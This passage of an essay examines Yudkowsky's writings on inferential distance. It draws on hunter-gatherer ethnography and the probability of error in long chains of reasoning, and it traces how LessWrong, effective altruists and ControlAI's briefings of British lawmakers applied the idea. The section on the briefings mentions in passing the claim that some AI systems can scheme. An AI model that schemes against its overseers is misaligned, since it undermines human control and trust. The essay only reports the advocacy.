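Another commenter doubted that ancestral bands shared all their knowledge, citing shamans in present-day isolated cultures who train for several years. The commenter argued that some of the shamans' advice must amount to telling people to eat a herb without saying why, because the explanation would take too long.

Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so the best evidence comes from recent hunter-gatherers, though they also trade, farm a little and deal with governments. Some of it supports Yudkowsky. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, asked all 132 inhabitants of a BaYaka village in the Republic of the Congo who they shared foraging skills with and who they shared the locations of food with. News about food, the real equivalent of Yudkowsky's oasis, travelled widely. About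 45% of the links for food locations ran in both directions, compared with 8% for skills. Such news depends on knowledge of the forest that people already share.

They acquire much of that knowledge early. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the Aka, also of the Congo Basin, which found that ten-year-olds had 70% of the skills and knowledge needed to survive in the forest. The same paper gives the average camp size as 25 to 35 people, and learning from many trusted people at close quarters also tends to make everyone's knowledge more alike.

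Medicine is an exception. Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge-Sharing Networks in Hunter-Gatherers and the Evolution of Cumulative Culture*, studied 219 BaYaka in four camps. Knowledge of plants for foraging was common across a camp, but people shared knowledge of medicinal plants mainly with spouses, blood relatives and in-laws. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, cite the same research as finding that members of one BaYaka population together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all.

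The pattern extends well beyond the Congo. Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen (2021), in *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*, analysed 547 ethnographic passages about experts and found that medical knowledge tended to be specialised and secret. They saw no meaningful difference between foraging, herding and farming cultures. Because they had searched for passages about experts, they couldn't measure how common experts were. Still, Yudkowsky's statement that all background knowledge was universal is clearly too strong.

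But specialist knowledge doesn't have to be many steps away. Someone who knows 20 plants that a neighbour doesn't can teach them one at a time, each in a single step such as "this bark is good for coughs". The commenter's shamans are a better counterexample, because long training might involve ideas that build on one another. Singh (2018), in *The cultural evolution of shamanism*, cites a review that found shamans in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies, and confirms that becoming one can require prolonged training. But he argues that shamans win trust by seeming to become a different kind of being through initiation and trance, so that people believe they can deal with invisible forces. Their reputation needn't depend on a body of reasoned knowledge.

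A case from the Ashéninka of western Amazonia fits this account, though they are not a forager band. *Substances, relationships and the omnipresence of the body* describes Shoéshi, a shaman famous far beyond his village. Botanists took him on walks to identify medicinal plants. Whenever a plant was difficult, he fell behind and his relatives rushed to answer first. He scored among the lowest. The researcher warns against generalising from him, though he doesn't seem to have been very exceptional.

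Shamans are stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about listeners. Their patients hear statements about spirits without any support they can check, yet don't conclude that the shaman is a liar or an idiot. If ancestral bands had shamans too, people were used to the idea that someone might know things they didn't. The first half of the premise is still fairly plausible, since explainers in small bands probably seldom had to build one new concept on another. But the evidence counts against the second half, that listeners could safely dismiss any claim without obvious support.

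Even if the premise is true, it doesn't show that people inherited the habit. When one commenter offered an evolutionary reason why children believe what they are told, another made up an equally neat story predicting the reverse, to show how easy such stories are to produce. There are also explanations that don't involve evolution. People talk mostly with family, friends and colleagues who share their background, and could learn from this to expect short distances. Nathan and colleagues point out that practice makes some of an expert's thinking automatic, so experts remember less of the steps they took than beginners, who work deliberately and can report theirs. This would lead experts to leave out steps in the way Yudkowsky describes. His remedy is the same whichever explanation is right.

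### Humbug and accumulated error

Listeners have good reason to be wary of claims they can't follow. One commenter argued that a person who accepts distant conclusions on the speaker's word will also accept humbug, because the two look alike to someone who can't follow the reasoning. A listener is then rational to withhold belief until the speaker has laid out every step.

This justifies doubting the claim, but not deciding that the speaker is crazy, the reaction Yudkowsky complains about. Listeners can also judge some claims by their results. Singh contrasts shamans with canoe builders, whose credibility depends on producing a canoe that works. Results are a poorer guide in medicine, where many patients recover whatever the healer does.

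An honest speaker can also be wrong, and another commenter argued that this makes long informal arguments extremely weak evidence. Suppose that a conclusion needs all *n* steps of a chain, and that each step has the same probability *r* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the whole chain is right is *r*ⁿ. It stays above one half as long as

*n* < ln(0.5) / ln(*r*) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *r*)

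where the approximation holds when *r* is close to 1.

| Reliability of each step | Longest chain with better than even odds | Chance that a 100-step chain is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 13 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 68 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 90% |

The commenter was right that errors add up quickly. A 50% chance of being right is also a low standard. Someone who wants to be 90% sure of the conclusion can use at most 2 steps if each is 95% reliable, or 10 if each is 99% reliable.

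Much more reliable steps do allow much longer chains, although the commenter went on to claim otherwise. The commenter took the usable length to be proportional to the logarithm of the reliability, but the formula has that logarithm in the denominator. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% makes the usable chain about five times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it about fifty times as long. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) gives a matching figure for proofs, where one error per thousand steps makes a proof of more than seven hundred steps more likely to have failed than not.

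Checking intermediate results improves the odds further. Take a chain of 100 steps at 99% reliability, which has a 37% chance of being right. Suppose the reasoner stops after every ten steps to check the result, and that the check catches nine out of ten faulty results and never rejects a sound one. The reasoner redoes any block that fails, starting afresh, until it passes. Ten steps are all right 90.4% of the time, so the chance that a block is sound once it has passed is

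0.904 / (0.904 + 0.1 × 0.096) ≈ 0.99

and the chance that all ten blocks are sound is about 90%. An experiment that confirms an intermediate conclusion can do even more, because the conclusion no longer depends on the steps that led to it.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. The commenter noted that informal arguments tend to rely on the speaker being unable to imagine an alternative. If one blind spot causes several errors, they will cluster in the same chains, and more chains will be free of errors than the table implies. But a reasoner with that blind spot will probably also miss the errors when checking, so it helps to have someone else check.

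The history of mathematics suggests that long chains don't require formal methods, contrary to the commenter's conclusion. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that confidence in theorems can't come from the formal derivations that supposedly underlie ordinary proofs, because those derivations would be too long. He discusses the psychological and social factors that build belief instead. Computers can now check many formal derivations line by line, which weakens his argument for those theorems, but mathematicians trusted long proofs before they had such help. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* offers one reason they could. Any single path through a proof becomes less reliable as it gets longer, but the number of separate paths between two points grows, and together they can raise confidence almost to certainty. The case for evolution similarly rests on fossils, anatomy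 and much else, so a mistake about one of them needn't invalidate the whole case.

Many steps in an explanation carry no such risk, because they introduce concepts. Learning what "natural selection" means can't make evolution false. But the listener may misunderstand the concept, and the same arithmetic applies to misunderstandings. A listener with a 95% chance of following each step has probably failed to follow at least one by the fourteenth. Explainers can improve those odds as reasoners do, by stopping every few steps to check. They can ask a question that a confused listener would get wrong.

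## How LessWrong and effective altruism used the essays

Yudkowsky cared about where explanations should begin because he had been telling people his ideas about artificial intelligence and nobody had taken them up. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, he writes that he learned why from failing to teach one man Bayes's theorem in 2002. The ideas depended on his earlier work on human rationality, which he now explained starting with Bayes. He could find no good introduction for beginners online, since most sources stated the theorem and defined its terms without explaining why it mattered.

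Yudkowsky therefore wrote "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" and gave up on everything he had written before 2003. The failed explanation wasn't his only reason, since he thought most of that earlier work was obsolete anyway. He also admits he was wrong to think he had found the beginning.

The episode changed his mind about universities too. He had assumed they survived by controlling credentials, since anyone could learn from books. He concluded that explaining a complicated subject takes months or years, with carefully made textbooks and professional teachers. One commenter objected that a motivated student needs only good textbooks. Others replied that some people have trouble learning from books, and that a book can't answer questions.

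### The order of the Sequences

The Sequences are structured as one would expect from someone who had reached this conclusion. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its main discussion site, the EA Forum, describes the Sequences as thematic collections of posts to read in a specific order. An argument about AI that relies on ideas about evidence has to come after those ideas, which in turn have to come after some probability. *Double Illusion of Transparency* opens by naming two earlier posts that it follows. The same reasoning helps to explain the length of the Sequences, because a writer who can't find out what each reader knows has to include every step that some of them might lack.

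More than a dozen of Yudkowsky's posts from the next ten months, including "Why Quantum?" and "A Premature Word on AI", link back to *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, so he evidently kept the problem in mind. But his own recollection is the only evidence for how the project began, and any long series of posts needs some order.

Some readers have since treated the order of the Sequences as optional. There are hundreds of posts, and the order is little use to someone who stops after ten. In 2022 a LessWrong member published a post called "PSA: The Sequences don't need to be read in sequence", and others were circulating summaries and rankings of selected highlights.

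### Advice to writers

LessWrong's concept page on the *Illusion of Transparency* collects the 2007 essays with later posts on teaching and writing, the latest from January 2026. The site's page on writing lists inferential distance as a related topic, and its 2019 FAQ links to the essay on inferential distance. These pages mainly introduce the terms, while three posts from 2022 and 2023 use them to give advice.

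John Wentworth, in *Call For Distillers* (2022), cites *Double Illusion of Transparency* and addresses researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks many of them explain their work badly, and he asks for specialists who can turn other people's mathematics into intuitive explanations and new examples. These "distillers" should do most of the work of closing the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither of them has to. Wentworth says he published one of his posts about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because it was so hard to explain, and he still didn't think he had explained it very well. Distillers have the advantage of having been beginners recently, though the curse of knowledge presumably sets in for them too.

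Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) draws on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* to remind people that inferential gaps can be large and that most life experience is hard to convey in a few words. Bensinger gives this as a reason to be more open to unusual beliefs, so his advice is for listeners as much as writers. He also asks people to paraphrase what others say, and to try to state an opposing view as well as its supporters would. The second practice protects better against the double illusion of transparency, because Yudkowsky's listener in 2002 could paraphrase him to Yudkowsky's satisfaction but couldn't have reproduced the reasoning.

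*No, You Need to Write Clearer* (2023), by Nicholas Kross, cites *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* and argues that alignment researchers share so few assumptions that writers are wholly responsible for being understood. Kross advises them to write down steps they would normally skip, explain each concept in several ways, draw diagrams and link to pages that set out their assumptions.

One commenter objected that researchers could reasonably write only for people who already accept their premises, and Kross added a note agreeing that clarity matters less in small groups like that. Another doubted that more detail helps outsiders, since few will read a long piece carefully. Cutting explanation also carries a risk. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said he cut about every fourth sentence when writing for very bright readers, to avoid boring them, and another replied that they were now less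 willing to read his writing.

### Popularity and results

Readers' votes have given *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* 422 points on LessWrong, compared with 194 for *Illusion of Transparency* and 128 for *Double Illusion of Transparency*. Some readers recognised their own experience in them. One who taught a specialised trade resolved to look for steps they had been leaving out. Another had taken a group of gifted 13-year-olds through Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, and thought the children were following until they cried out at the end that "infinity is infinity!"

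None of this shows that anyone explained things better afterwards. Enjoying an explanation isn't good evidence of having understood it. One commenter loved *QED*, Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum physics, at age nine, and was shocked to realise years later that it hadn't taught them any physics. Another suggested that the book might at least have made it easier to learn physics later.

The closest thing to a record of results concerns distillation. After Wentworth's post *Call For Distillers*, people ran distillation contests, and a training programme for alignment researchers took up the practice. A LessWrong member who later reviewed the post found some of the results great but many "kinda meh", partly because beginners were writing distillations to learn a subject. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had asked for skilled specialists, so the disappointing results are weak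 evidence against his proposal. They do suggest that knowing about the problem is not enough to solve it, although this is one reader's impression. A commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition* likewise thought that nobody really knows how to produce great explanations. The commenter considered the illusion of transparency the main trap in judging them, and recommended trying to use what one has supposedly learned.

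The vocabulary saves time among people who know it, but writers also have to explain it to everyone else. A college teacher called Kross's post one of the clearer ones on LessWrong, but didn't know what "inferential gaps" were. Bensinger published a longer version of *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* on the EA Forum with less jargon, but in the comments he listed the same term among those effective altruists should use routinely. A commenter objected that it was unintuitive and sent readers to do "link homework" when a few plain words would have been enough. Bensinger replied that his norms already encourage people to use jargon only if they can explain it on request.

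### Shrimp at dinner

*Why is it so hard to convince people of EA?* (2026) describes a dinner where the author was explaining effective altruism and someone remarked that effective altruists care more about shrimp than anything else. Some effective altruists do support work on the welfare of farmed shrimp. To defend that work, the author would have had to explain why animal welfare matters, what makes a being morally relevant, why people neglect large numbers, how shrimp bodies work and what consciousness is. The author thinks nobody can get through all that in one dinner and advises effective altruists not to raise such topics with newcomers.

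The author recommends holding back the conclusion until the listener is ready for it, which differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's advice to lay out the steps. Most teaching works this way, but holding back the conclusion is harder to justify once a listener has asked about it. The author usually replies that not all effective altruists agree about shrimp, then moves quickly to malaria nets or lead poisoning, which leaves the question unanswered.

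A commenter suggested a better reply, that some effective altruists think we shouldn't be cruel to animals, however small, especially the ones we eat. Most listeners already accept something close to this, so following it takes a single inferential step. The reply makes the concern for shrimp intelligible, though it doesn't show that shrimp should come before the homeless people of Cambridge. Another commenter reported that factory farming, one of the author's safer topics, is not a safe way to introduce effective altruism in China, while AI seems to be, so advice about which topics are too distant holds only for a particular audience.

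The author had also noticed that people who already knew something about effective altruism were more hostile than people who had never heard of it. Inferential distance doesn't easily explain this, because some exposure should have brought them closer. *Idea Inoculation Inferential Distance*, an earlier LessWrong post, offers a possible reason. A quick or bad explanation can leave people with a distorted version of an idea, and they then reject the real one whenever they meet it. But those guests may also have understood the idea and disliked it, or disliked the effective altruists they had met, as the author suggests some had. Stories from parties can't distinguish between these explanations.

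Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, has published guidance on "reasoning transparency", which asks researchers to state how confident they are and what supports each claim. The guidance parallels the essays rather than applying them. It is meant to help readers judge how far to trust a conclusion, while Yudkowsky was concerned with whether readers could follow the argument at all.

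### Briefing lawmakers

Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) quotes *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* on how far back an explanation has to start. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, and between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. She advises assuming no background knowledge, replacing terms such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions, and explaining how AI systems work before claiming that some of them can scheme.

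She also looks for beliefs that keep people from accepting the argument. One parliamentarian assured her that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Such assumptions often stay unspoken, so she asks questions to bring them out. This goes a little beyond the essay, in which Yudkowsky doesn't say how to find out what an audience accepts.

Some of her methods avoid the long explanation. For example, she shows lawmakers a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, signed by prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. Lawmakers can take the warning seriously on the signatories' authority without following the reasoning. This may well work better than an argument in a 45-minute meeting, and it fits the evidence from shamans' patients that people will accept claims they can't check from someone they regard as an expert.

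García Martínez also wants her points to be memorable, so that lawmakers can explain the issue to constituents in their own words. One example is "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of programming its abilities line by line. A slogan like this is useful to a politician, but Yudkowsky's listener could repeat it without understanding it. She is wary of compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell her that a meeting wasted their time. She instead counts actions, such as offering an introduction or publicly supporting the campaign. These are good measures of support, though a lawmaker can support a campaign without understanding the case for it.

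One in three of the lawmakers she met signed a statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems need regulation. People had told her beforehand that no lawmaker would accept such strong wording. ControlAI later reported that it had briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and won the support of more than 110 in the UK. The campaign was a political success, but it also used opinion polls, press articles and persistent follow-up emails, and it briefed only lawmakers who had agreed to meet. Without a comparison group that heard a different briefing, nobody can tell how much the careful explanations contributed.

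### Excuses and condescension

A speaker who has learned about inferential distance can use it to blame the audience. Kross's post *No, You Need to Write Clearer* grew out of a complaint that Yudkowsky himself does this, saying confusing things and then faulting people for misreading him. A commenter on the post added that Yudkowsky had left two podcast hosts, neither of them stupid, confused by the end of their interviews. A commenter named douglas on *Double Illusion of Transparency* thought that ideas are most often hard to explain because they are nonsense, and that the people explaining them often overlook this.

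*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* contains the best reply to the charge that the idea of inferential distance excuses bad writing. Yudkowsky writes, "If you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself," and criticises the biologist who decides that non-scientists are idiots. By that standard, a writer who tells confused readers that the inferential distance is too great is admitting to having left out steps. If Yudkowsky does blame his readers, it is fair to criticise him for ignoring his own advice, but that doesn't count against the idea.

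The essay on inferential distance is a weaker defence against the charge that the term lets people treat disagreement as ignorance, because the biologist in Yudkowsky's main example is right and the only question is how to persuade the listener.

A commenter on *Why is it so hard to convince people of EA?* wrote that effective altruists enjoy debating anyone who uses the right jargon, but tend to assume that other objectors haven't understood. The commenter then discussed two second-year medical students whose university group kept telling them to drop out and study something else. The usual argument for this advice is that a new doctor adds little, because someone equally capable would otherwise have filled the place. The post accepted this argument and objected only that the advice came too late. The commenter understood the argument and took it further, pointing out that it applies at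 least as well to the AI safety jobs that effective altruists recommend instead, where even more people compete for each position.
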